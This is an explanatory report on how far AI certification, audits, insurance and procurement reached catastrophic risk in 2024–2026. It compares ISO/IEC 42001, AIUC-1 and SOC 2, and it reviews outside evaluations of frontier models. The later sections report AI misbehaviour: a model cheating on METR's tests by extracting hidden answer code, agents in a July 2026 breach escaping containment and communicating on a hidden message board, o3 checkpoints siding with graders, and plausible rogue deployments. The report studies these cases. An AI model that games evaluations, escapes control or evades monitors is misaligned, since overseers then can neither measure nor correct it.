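# Whether certification, audits, insurance and procurement reached catastrophic AI risk, 2024–2026

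## Four kinds of assurance, and what it means to reach catastrophic risk

AI assurance is the checking of AI products and the companies behind them by someone other than the maker, so that others can rely on claims they could not easily test themselves. A hospital that buys an AI transcription tool cannot inspect the model inside it, and neither can its insurer or its patients. Buyers of boilers and electric lamps once had much the same problem, and businesses that sell and buy AI have mostly borrowed the remedies developed in those trades: certificates, audits, insurance and pointed questions from customers.

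A certificate shows that its holder has met a published standard. One such standard is AIUC-1, which covers AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision) and comes from a startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). When the company launched, Fortune (2025) described the standard as combining existing material, such as the EU's AI Act and the US standards agency's risk framework, with auditable requirements specific to agents. A software firm that passes can show the certificate to worried buyers.

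An audit examines one company closely, using information the public cannot see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines an AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and continuing evaluation against standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Access is the most demanding requirement. According to the same paper, most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products.

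Insurance transfers a loss to an insurer in exchange for a premium. For example, a policy might cover a retailer that has to honour a refund policy its chatbot invented. The law professor Weil (2026) notes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that underwriters at Lloyd's of London now back policies for losses from chatbot errors, and that the reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Insurers act as checkers because they want to understand a risk before they price it.

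The remaining channel is procurement. Before a bank buys an AI tool, its purchasing staff will typically send the vendor a spreadsheet of questions about where the data goes, whether the vendor trains models on it, and what happens in an outage. Bad answers can lose the sale. In practice the channels overlap. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, describe smaller AI vendors that buy insurance to win corporate contracts and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get coverage.

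### Ordinary and catastrophic risk

Ordinary AI risk covers errors, privacy breaches, bias, copyright claims and similar problems that cause limited losses. For example, a chatbot might quote a customer the wrong price, and the firm would refund the difference and fix the bot. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, no combination of current methods fully eliminates fabricated information, flawed code or misleading medical advice.

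Catastrophic AI risk is the chance of mass casualties, or of comparable damage to society, through dangerous capabilities, misuse or loss of control.

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could enable severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it that way. One example would be finding flaws in the encryption that protects bank payments, which was no longer far-fetched by December 2026. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the White House and leading AI companies reassured the public that AI companies' recent discoveries bearing on the security of cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

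Misuse needs a person with bad intentions. The usual scenario is a novice who makes and releases a pathogen with a model's help. Several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help such a novice, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop or correct. For example, an agent might escape its sealed test environment, copy itself to rented servers and keep attacking other companies' networks while its developer looks for a way to shut it off. In July 2026 a breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed weakened safeguards and failed containment. Weil argues that the worst scenarios would happen through the same failures.

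Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, told Ortutay and Chan (2026), in *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios*, that the worst scenarios are "sci-fi". If he is right, it matters little whether a certificate covers them.

The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), known as SB 53, also sets a legal threshold for catastrophic risk: more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a single incident of certain kinds. The Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons among them, along with autonomous cyberattack. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) distinguishes these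 risks from more immediate worries such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

A billion dollars is near the bottom of the range of catastrophic losses, though. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) puts the cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion worldwide and that of the coronavirus pandemic at roughly $16 trillion for the United States alone. A check could meet the Californian definition and still not cover the worst cases.

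### Who gets checked

A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models. A deployer uses or builds on a model that someone else trained. Deployers exist in every industry, but there are only a few frontier developers.

Commercial assurance has developed mainly around deployers and the software vendors that sell to them. AIUC-1 applies to agents, and the policies Weil lists cover chatbot mistakes and deepfake fraud. Trout and colleagues want insurance to do far more, but they concede that sophisticated risk modelling for frontier systems is still missing. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the details of how developers build and safeguard their systems remain largely opaque to users, insurers, investors and policymakers.

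Most catastrophic risk arises upstream, with the model's developer. Whether a model can help someone make a pathogen depends on how the developer trained it and what safeguards they added. An auditor certifying a clinic's booking assistant will want to know how it handles patient records, but probably won't examine the underlying model.

The division is imperfect. A deployer could itself cause a disaster by giving an agent control of a power grid. Suppliers can, in principle, pass a customer's question up the supply chain to the developer. Because development is concentrated among a few companies, thousands of businesses can also depend on the same faulty model, which is part of why insurers worry about correlated losses.

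### Why anyone asks for the check

Suppose an outside firm spends a month at a frontier developer testing whether a model can escape the environment meant to contain it. The firm's report could be identical in each of the following cases.

A company may get an audit because of market demand, as when a large customer refuses to sign a contract without one or an insurer refuses to quote. A statute may require the audit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would require the largest developers to retain licensed private auditors. Officials may also press a company to get an audit when no statute requires it. Something like this happened in December 2026, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the signatories of a White House accord, agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House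 says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Finally, a developer may have promised an audit in its own safety policy and then carried it out.

A company's reason for being audited determines what happens when the audit becomes inconvenient. If it drops an audit its customers demanded, it loses sales, and if it drops one the law requires, it faces a regulator. If it promised the audit only to itself, it can change the promise. The reason also affects who sets the terms. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that involve non-public information, as one would expect when the developer invites the assessor.

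Companies can have mixed motives. Under a pilot scheme that Connecticut enacted in 2026, a certificate from an approved private verifier would help a company defend itself in court, so a company might buy one for partly legal and partly commercial reasons. Still, the White House audits are evidence of government pressure rather than proof of market demand.

### Four questions to ask of any check

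Certificates, audits, insurance policies and procurement questionnaires are different kinds of things, so comparing them requires a common test. The working test below does not come from a regulator or standards body.

1. Does the check name the hazard? A general commitment to responsible AI does not. A requirement to test whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent does.
2. Does anyone examine evidence about it? Somebody other than the developer has to look at test results, logs or the model itself, as opposed to filing a signed statement.
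3. Does money or access depend on the finding? A premium, a contract or permission to release a model might hang on it.
4. Did the developer change something because of it?

Whether assurance changed a product is the hardest question to answer, because companies seldom explain why they altered one and might have done so anyway. It is also the question that matters most to anyone who would be harmed. The White House accord allows only a partial answer. It names a hazard, since the companies agreed to controls meant to keep models from unexpectedly getting into digital or technical systems. The rest is unknown because the companies had until 31 December to hire the auditors.

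### The model from fire insurance

People who hope that insurers will make AI safer nearly always cite fire insurance as a precedent. In eighteenth-century Philadelphia, a homeowner who built in brick also protected the neighbours, but had no reason to take that benefit into account. An insurer that covered most of the street did, and according to Trout, this is why fire insurers promoted brick construction and better firefighting equipment.

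Electricity brought a newer hazard. In 1892 fire insurers considered refusing to cover the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, where builders had strung miles of untried wiring close to façades of jute and plaster. According to Underwriters Laboratories' authorised history, *Engineering Progress* (2016), the insurers brought in William Merrill, a young electrical engineer from Boston, to inspect the site, and they wrote the policies at least partly because of his inspections. In 1894, with backing from underwriters and some equipment makers, he opened a testing laboratory above a Chicago fire patrol station, with equipment that UL Research Institutes' *Our History* values at $350. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose mark is now on billions of products.

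Fire testing does well on the four questions. The hazard was named, and insurers remembered the Chicago fire of 1871, which destroyed more than 17,500 buildings. Merrill's staff examined evidence directly. Their first report, in March 1894, concerned an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it was fireproof and non-absorbent, and they found it fireproof but absorbent. From 1906 they ran a label service, with inspectors who followed products back to the factory. Money depended on the findings, because the laboratory sent favourable results to insurance organisations and only about half of the products passed. People also made changes. The fair's director strengthened the fire department and the water supply when the insurers hesitated, and some years later sprinkler manufacturers began making the improvements indicated by the laboratory's critical reports.

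UL's record has blemishes, even in a history the company commissioned. A fire at the fair killed twelve firemen in the summer of 1893. UL's work also helped to make asbestos popular in homes and schools, so a check that reduced the risk of fire increased a hazard that nobody had yet identified.

People still disagree about who has to pay for such a laboratory. Weil argues that UL earned its authority in the decades when it answered to the underwriters whose capital was at stake. The dates only partly support him. UL separated its finances from the insurers' national board in 1917 and was then funded by manufacturers' fees, and its output of labels rose from fifty million a year in 1915 to fifty million a month in 1923. But prominent underwriters still sat on the councils that reviewed its findings, and an insurance manager chaired its board from 1921 to 1938, so insurers stayed involved in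 the work after they stopped paying for it. Weil also argues that people who buy a lamp are usually the people it might burn, whereas much of the harm from frontier AI would fall on people other than the buyers.

### The hope, and who doubts it

Proponents want AI standards, audits, insurance and procurement to reinforce one another. A standard sets out the precautions a developer should take, and an auditor checks whether the developer has taken them. The insurer uses the audit to set the premium, so a careful developer pays less. That developer also sells more, because it can show its certificate and insurance cover to customers who would otherwise hesitate. The insurer learns from claims which precautions work, and because it profits when losses are avoided, it funds safety research and tightens the standard. Everyone involved can act out of self-interest. Policies are renewed every year,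 so their terms can change faster than most legislatures move.

Trout extends the argument to catastrophes. He writes that pooling risk does little for rare, enormous losses, so an insurer heavily exposed to them can protect itself only by modeling the danger in advance, monitoring the developer and insisting on safeguards.

Some of the people who hold this view have a stake in it. In the Cosmos Institute's *What Will You Build For*, Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive and an early Anthropic employee, describes his work as underwriting frontier AI systems through insurance and standards. His co-founder Rajiv Dattani was chief operating officer of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, though he states that he finished the underlying research before he joined and without the company's money. His support has conditions, including transparency rules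 and clearer liability. Weil, who has no such tie, would make liability insurance compulsory for developers, and he limits his claim to the insurable layer, the harms that private capital could pay for. Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and the non-profit Fathom favor licensed private verifiers over insurers.

The main doubters are Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), whose *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* draws on two decades of cyber insurance. Cyber insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed how firms had set up their defences. They priced most policies by revenue or industry, so spending more on security often did not lower a firm's premium. Some of the lawyers they supplied after a breach preferred that nobody write down which safeguards had been in place. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers likewise to help clients limit their liability without making the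 systems much safer. CSIS, a Washington think tank, worries instead in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers are writing AI out of their policies, and says catastrophic losses may need a federal backstop, a government promise to pay what private insurers cannot.

Trout accepts much of his critics' account of cyber insurance. Both sides welcomed California's SB 53, which makes large developers report their risks and safeguards. Trout sees such reporting as groundwork for a working insurance market. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to collect the data because, in their view, cyber insurers tried to do so for twenty years and failed.

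## What ISO/IEC 42001 and AI agent certificates examine

Several of the largest AI developers hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, for which the auditor examines the organisation rather than the model. Underwriters Laboratories, by contrast, tested the product itself, so if its staff found a paper fireproof, a builder could expect the same paper from a shop to resist fire too.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for how an organisation makes policies, assigns responsibility, deals with risks and corrects mistakes. The best-known standard of this kind is ISO 9001, which covers quality. A bakery with an ISO 9001 certificate has shown an auditor that it writes down its recipes, checks its loaves against them and follows up complaints,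 but certification does not depend on whether the auditor thinks the bread is good.

A-LIGN's *Certificate of Registration* (2025) for Automation Anywhere, an automation software company, states that the certificate does not extend to the company's products or services and bars the company from putting the certification mark on them. Google went further in *HIPAA and additional ISO certifications for the Gemini app* (2024), telling customers that ISO 42001 "certifies that Gemini has been developed, deployed, and maintained responsibly". An auditor working to the standard could at most confirm that Google has a system for trying to do so.

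### From the scope statement to the yearly audit

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) adopts ISO/IEC 42001 without changes. Under the standard, a company first decides which of its activities the management system will cover, and the definitions allow it to cover only part of the organisation. The company must take account of its legal duties and the requirements of customers and other interested parties, and document its decision.

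The company then writes its own risk criteria, which separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. The maker of a hospital transcription tool, for example, could decide to tolerate one misheard drug dose in ten thousand notes, or one in a million, and either figure would meet the requirement to have a criterion. Next, the company identifies its risks, estimates how likely each one is and how much it could harm the company, individuals and society, and decides which to deal with first. Schellman, a certification firm, tells clients that the assessment must cover likelihood and impact and compare the result with the criteria.

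A separate impact assessment covers how the AI system could affect individuals, groups and societies. The company must consider "foreseeable misuse" as well as intended use, and that phrase is probably the closest the main requirements come to catastrophic risk. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (2025), a guide to these assessments, puts system failures and misuse under one heading.

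The company also chooses controls, the measures that limit each risk, and compares them with the 38 listed in the standard's Annex A. Most of the listed controls concern procedures and records. One requires the company to define how it will test the system and by what criteria. Others cover event logs, the origin of data, and a channel for staff to report concerns. The company may omit a control if it justifies the omission in a document called the statement of applicability, and it may add controls of its own. Google Cloud accordingly tells customers, on its page *ISO/IEC 42001*, that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A designated manager approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

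The company must audit itself at planned intervals, and senior managers must review the results. The outside certifier normally conducts its first audit in two stages. It reads the company's documents, then conducts interviews and samples records to see whether staff do what the documents describe. Automation Anywhere's certificate runs for three years, from October 2025 to October 2028, and the certifier returns about once a year during that time for a shorter surveillance audit. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certificate in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings, according to Patil's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023*.

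### Which developers hold it, and for what

Google announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for the Gemini app on 6 December 2024. Manfra (2024), the head of risk and compliance at Google Cloud, announced one for the cloud business twelve days later. Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate, issued by Schellman, on 13 January and described itself as one of the first frontier AI labs to achieve it. OpenAI also has one, although its *Security & privacy* page gives no date. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) includes ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards the company refers to, which is not a claim to hold the certificate.

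The certificates are evidently aimed at customers. Google promised them "peace of mind" about their data, and Microsoft tells business customers in its *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview* that they can use its certificate in their own compliance assessments. This is therefore market-driven assurance, and it has reached frontier developers.

The published scopes are mostly lists of products. Microsoft's overview names Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, and a further Microsoft certificate covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot. AWS's first certificate named four services. OpenAI uses broader wording, saying that its management system covers "consumer and business AI products and models", with OpenAI as producer and provider. The word "models" extends the scope to the systems that run the applications. It is less clear whether this includes a model that OpenAI has trained but not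 released, since nobody is yet using it as a consumer or business product.

Anthropic's announcement directs readers to the certificate on the company's Trust Center but does not state its scope. The public registry entry, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), does not give the scope either. Anthropic lists the certificate in a help article about commercial products such as Claude for Work, which suggests, but does not establish, that the scope is defined by product.

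A certificate that covers only products on sale can leave out the period before release, when a developer may spend weeks using a new model for its own research, with access to the company's code and computers. An auditor then has no reason to look at that period, although a loss of control could begin there. The omission need not be an attempt to hide anything, since companies certify the management of the products their customers buy.

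### Auditing a model that helps with biological weapons

Suppose a certified developer finishes a new model in March, and its own tests show that the model gives real help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The developer adds filters to block such requests and releases the model in April. The certifier makes its yearly visit in June.

The auditor must establish whether the model is in scope. If it is, the standard requires the company to reassess risks when significant changes occur, so the auditor must ask whether anyone did so for this model and see the record. The impact assessment must also cover foreseeable misuse. A developer whose own tests revealed the danger can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable, so an assessment that left it out should count as a nonconformity, a failure to meet a requirement, which the company must then correct. The auditor must also check that the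 developer compared the risk with its own criteria, that the statement of applicability includes the filters, that somebody monitors whether they work, and that a manager accepted the remaining risk.

Audits work by sampling, so their depth depends largely on the auditor's judgment. One auditor may ask for the raw results of the biology tests, the qualifications of the people who ran them and a log of blocked requests, while another may accept a signed assessment and a two-page summary.

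The auditor need not run the model, try to get past its filters, or decide whether the developer's limit is sensible. For example, the criteria might allow release as long as the model raises a novice's chance of success by no more than a set figure, even if outside biologists would find that figure alarming. If the developer stayed under it and a manager signed, the management system conforms. The standard does not require anyone to publish the impact assessment, and the developer decides which interested parties may see it. The auditor has no say over the release, which in this case happened two months before the visit.

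A model still in the laboratory could escape even these questions, if the scope covered only products on sale.

### AIUC-1 and the misuse of agents

AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents that AIUC pairs with insurance, names catastrophic misuse, which the main requirements and Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 do not. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 controls in the January 2026 version, grouped under six kinds of risk that include privacy, security, reliability and society. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists two controls under Society, one for guardrails against the use of AI in cyberattacks and one for guardrails against "catastrophic system misuse". Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, mentions threats to national security under the same heading. Aguardic, which sells software for blocking harmful AI outputs, links the catastrophic control to weapons and to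 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

The evidence needed to satisfy it looks weaker. As CompliancePoint, a compliance consultancy, words the two controls, a company must "implement or document" guardrails. If that is an accurate summary, a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model might be able to comply by recording the safeguards that the model's developer already provides. Aguardic offers detection logs and records of blocked attempts as evidence for the cyberattack control, and leaves its customers to define what counts as misuse for their own product. Such logs show that a filter is running, but not what the model could do for someone who got past it, which a test for dangerous capabilities would measure.

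The obligation falls on the company that submits its agent for certification, usually the seller. A firm that sells a customer-service agent built on a frontier developer's model can add a filter to the agent, and has a commercial reason to do so, but it cannot retrain the model. If a frontier developer sought the certificate for its own agent, the certificate would bind a company able to change the model.

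AIUC-1 does have some connection to the developers of the underlying models. The Cloud Security Alliance lists due diligence on vendors among AIUC-1's requirements, and CompliancePoint lists the collection of model cards, the documents in which developers describe their models. AIUC has also recommended to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, that records of AI failures distinguish faults in the model from other causes and note which providers the affected company depended on. These measures would help an insurer see when many policyholders rely on one developer. However, a seller can collect a model card without the developer changing anything.

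Guardrails on business agents also probably do not cover the systems that pose the greatest danger. Someone who wanted help with a pathogen would more likely ask a developer's own chatbot, or a model that anyone can download, than a retailer's returns assistant. For loss of control, the more relevant part of AIUC-1 is its testing for unauthorised tool calls, in which an agent takes an action its operator has not allowed. This testing goes beyond reviewing management procedures because it examines how the agent behaves, and an unauthorised tool call is a small version of the loss of control that people fear.

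arc42's *AIUC-1*, a reference page on software quality, warns that the AIUC-1 standard is the commercial initiative of a single small company, AIUC. The company can revise it much faster than ISO could revise a standard through its national members. It also sells the result, so it gains from a standard that customers respect and applicants can pass.

### Security certificates and stolen weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's filters, so stealing the weights could undo every safeguard described above. Frontier developers hold security certificates, which a buyer might assume cover the weights.

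The two common security assessments are SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001. In a SOC 2 examination, an independent accounting firm reports on the controls a service company uses to protect its customers' information. A Type 2 report covers how well those controls worked over a period. ISO/IEC 27001 is a management-system standard like ISO/IEC 42001, but for information security, and the company again chooses its scope.

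OpenAI defines its scopes by product. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) lists eight business products and programmes, including ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Model weights are not on the list, since OpenAI does not sell them as a product. According to OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, the latest SOC 2 report covers security, availability, confidentiality and privacy from July 2025 to June 2026. Carahsoft, a reseller to governments, similarly mentions the production environment and the separation of customers' data when it describes Anthropic's examination in *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude*.

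A model's weights must be on production servers for it to answer customers, so an auditor who checks who can log in to those servers is checking part of the weights' protection, even if the audit's scope does not mention them. Copies on training clusters and research machines may fall outside the scope. The auditor also does not have to judge whether the controls would stop a foreign intelligence service, as opposed to a careless employee or an ordinary criminal.

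Anthropic describes how it protects its model weights in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published in December 2025 to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. In this case the pressure to protect the weights comes from the law, while customers can point to a report about their own data.

### The case for a process that can carry any hazard

ISO/IEC 42001 leaves open which kinds of risk it covers, which looks like its main fault but has a serious defence. A bank, a school and a frontier developer all have to be able to use the standard, and one of its notes describes its definition of risk as allowing "a broad vision of risk adaptable to any sector". A fixed list of hazards from 2023 would also have become outdated. On this view, a company can include biological weapons, autonomous hacking or loss of control in its management system, and an outsider then checks every year that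 it handles them as it promised.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk, sets thresholds for dangers including chemical and biological weapons and ties them to safeguards. If Anthropic adopted those thresholds as its risk criteria under ISO/IEC 42001, releasing a model above a threshold without the matching safeguards would become a nonconformity. Anthropic would have to find and correct the cause or risk losing its certificate, which would make the commitment stronger than an unaudited promise. Anthropic comes close to claiming that its certificate provides this kind of check when it lists the certificate under external assessments and says such certifications provide "independent validation of our risk frameworks".

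Anthropic claimed less in its original announcement, writing that the certification "builds on" earlier work that included the scaling policy. That wording leaves open whether Schellman's auditors examined the policy's thresholds. Only the scope statement and the statement of applicability could settle this, and companies rarely publish the latter.

A company can also remove a hazard it had included, or loosen the limit on it. Anthropic revised its scaling policy in February 2026. The standard lets a developer revise its criteria in either direction, provided that it plans the change, keeps records and gets management's approval. The required commitment to continual improvement applies to the management system, and a company could run that system well with a generous limit, so an auditor who objected to a looser limit on those grounds would have a weak case. The defence therefore holds for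 developers that already want to control catastrophic risk, and the standard gives them a useful discipline, but it offers little for a developer that would rather not examine that risk.

### The four questions applied

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the check name the hazard? | Only if the company does | Yes: catastrophic misuse, in broad terms | Data security, yes; theft of weights, not in OpenAI's product list |
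| Does anyone examine evidence about it? | An auditor samples the company's own assessments and records | An assessor reviews the agent's guardrails, possibly only on paper | An auditor checks controls around the products in scope |
| Does money or access depend on the finding? | Some business sales | Some business sales, and insurance | Some business sales |
| Did the developer change something? | Procedures, probably; no known change to a model | The agent's seller may add filters; no known change to a model | Access controls, probably; no known change made for the weights |

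Preparing for a first audit very likely changes a company, since staff have to write assessments and assign duties that may not have existed before. Anthropic mentions testing, monitoring and defined responsibilities among the things its certificate covers. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Google's mentions a model that the company delayed, restricted or retrained as a result of certification. Companies have no commercial incentive to make such changes for the certificate either, because buyers who require it want to see that it exists, and a developer that lost it could still release its next model immediately.

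## Outside evaluation and audit of frontier models, and who asks for it

A handful of organisations try to find out what frontier models can do, which the certifiers described above are not required to do. They have examined whether models can carry out long technical tasks without help, and whether the agents that developers use internally could escape human control. This work addresses catastrophic risk much more directly than certification does, but very little of it seems to have happened because a customer or an insurer asked for it.

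People in the field use "evaluation", "verification" and "audit" loosely, but *Frontier AI Auditing* separates them more carefully than most. An evaluation measures some property of a model or of the company that runs it, such as how many of fifty hacking exercises the model completes. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit combines the two and depends on inside access, so anybody with an ordinary account can evaluate a chatbot but can't audit its developer.

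The non-profit evaluator METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, which it had tested early on. METR did that work under non-disclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and lacked the access for a proper evaluation. Nobody formally expected the results to affect a release.

### What the outside testers did

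Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models before release by agreement with the developers. Some developers have given government testers internal documents and the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, the two bodies' testing found safety problems that the developers fixed before release. These fixes are the best evidence so far that an outside check changed a frontier model.

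The same paper found that, as of January 2026, most other evaluators rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its guardrails, the raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire about risk. The model cheated so often that METR could not reliably measure its time horizon, the length of software task, counted in human working time, that it completes half the time. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours, beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably, if it counted as success.

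METR didn't treat either number as robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and judged that the model could not fully automate AI research. It also found the cheating reassuring, because OpenAI had noticed such behaviour in its own use of the model and reported it. A later model that seemed better behaved might worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR's summary mentions no change to the model as a result of the test. In it, METR notes that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

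Earlier in the year, METR got better terms for a broader exercise, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a four-week window. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them hard to shut down, though it expected they would be able to within months.

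The four companies had no right to approve the published report, but they could redact information about themselves, and any of them could have left partway through without the public knowing. METR admits that its need for good relations with the companies affected its judgment about which redactions to resist, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Its conclusions may well be right, but if a fifth developer had quietly left, readers couldn't tell how it would have compared.

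### Reviewing the developer's own argument

Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, in which it writes the case that its models are safe enough and METR checks the reasoning. In October 2025, METR (2025) reviewed a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, and saw both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and expected Anthropic to update the public text to resemble the later one.

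The review METR published in May was more critical. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, partly based on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR still agreed with the conclusion because its own tests and other later evidence supported it, but judged the evidence in the report inadequate to establish it. Again it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

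These reviews led to changes only in what Anthropic wrote about its models. Such changes can matter, because a developer that has to repair a weak argument may find that the danger is greater than it thought, though in this case the repaired argument reached the same conclusion.

### An incident, and the limits of the invitation

The July 2026 breach involving OpenAI and Hugging Face let outsiders examine an actual failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* (Greenblatt, Cotra and Wijk, 2026) reports that OpenAI first gave METR's investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice when the data was insufficient. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), MINT Research's digest of recent work, the investigators had six days in all and used roughly 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct a message board the agents had used to communicate.

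The terms METR agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI published its own analysis on the same day as METR's findings. It found that complex cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced it. No outsider has checked that account, although understanding how the behaviour arose would matter most for preventing a repeat. Michael Chen, who advises California's emergency services office on AI, called for a third party to investigate it.

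OpenAI shut the model down, but not because of METR. A reader commenting on the investigation recalled that the company announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the model. OpenAI settled the investigation's scope the next day. Later that year, METR and Redwood Research staff found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents.

Apollo Research, which studies scheming (a model covertly pursuing its own goals while appearing to cooperate), wants outsiders to examine the training process. It argued in July 2026 that warning signs may appear partway through training and disappear by the final version, the only one most people test. It proposed that evaluators first test intermediate versions of the model, then examine the training data, and then review how the developer responded to signs of trouble.

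Apollo has tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run without safety training, according to MINT Research. In one scenario about breaking a promise, an early version sided with the grader against the developer's preferences 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time. A tester who saw only the late version would not know that training had made the behavior worse.

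### Who asked, and who paid

| Work | Who arranged it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release | UK and US governments, with developers' consent | Taxpayers |
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | METR and OpenAI | METR's donors; OpenAI gave access |
| METR's report on four developers | METR, with four volunteers | METR's donors; the developers gave access and staff time |
| METR's reviews for Anthropic | Anthropic, at first as practice for its own policy | METR's donors |
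| METR's investigation at OpenAI | METR and OpenAI | METR's donors |

METR runs mostly on donations from supporters including the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), several large foundations and the UK AI Security Institute. It also earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees, but it uses a large amount of free model access. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments.

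Developers mainly contributed access, and their reasons are only partly known. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes itself and its reviews as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under that policy, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, may request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 edition. METR still reviewed two sections of that edition in October and November, so Anthropic itself probably asked for the review.

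Apollo's work on o3 is harder to classify because MINT Research does not name a payer or a customer in its account. None of the cases in the table counts as market-driven assurance by the definition used here. Governments and philanthropists paid for the other evaluations, and the developers decided when to give access.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI before founding the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. Its 48 authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and AIUC. The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how far an audit can be trusted. The levels describe the auditor's confidence in its findings, so an audit could in principle reach a high level while finding that a company's safeguards are terrible.

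| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Skilfully hidden abilities, undisclosed systems, practice that differs from the paperwork | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Partial view inside key systems, safety documents, logs, staff interviews | Problems in areas nobody sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
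| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full view of all models, authority to examine anything | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Evasion methods nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

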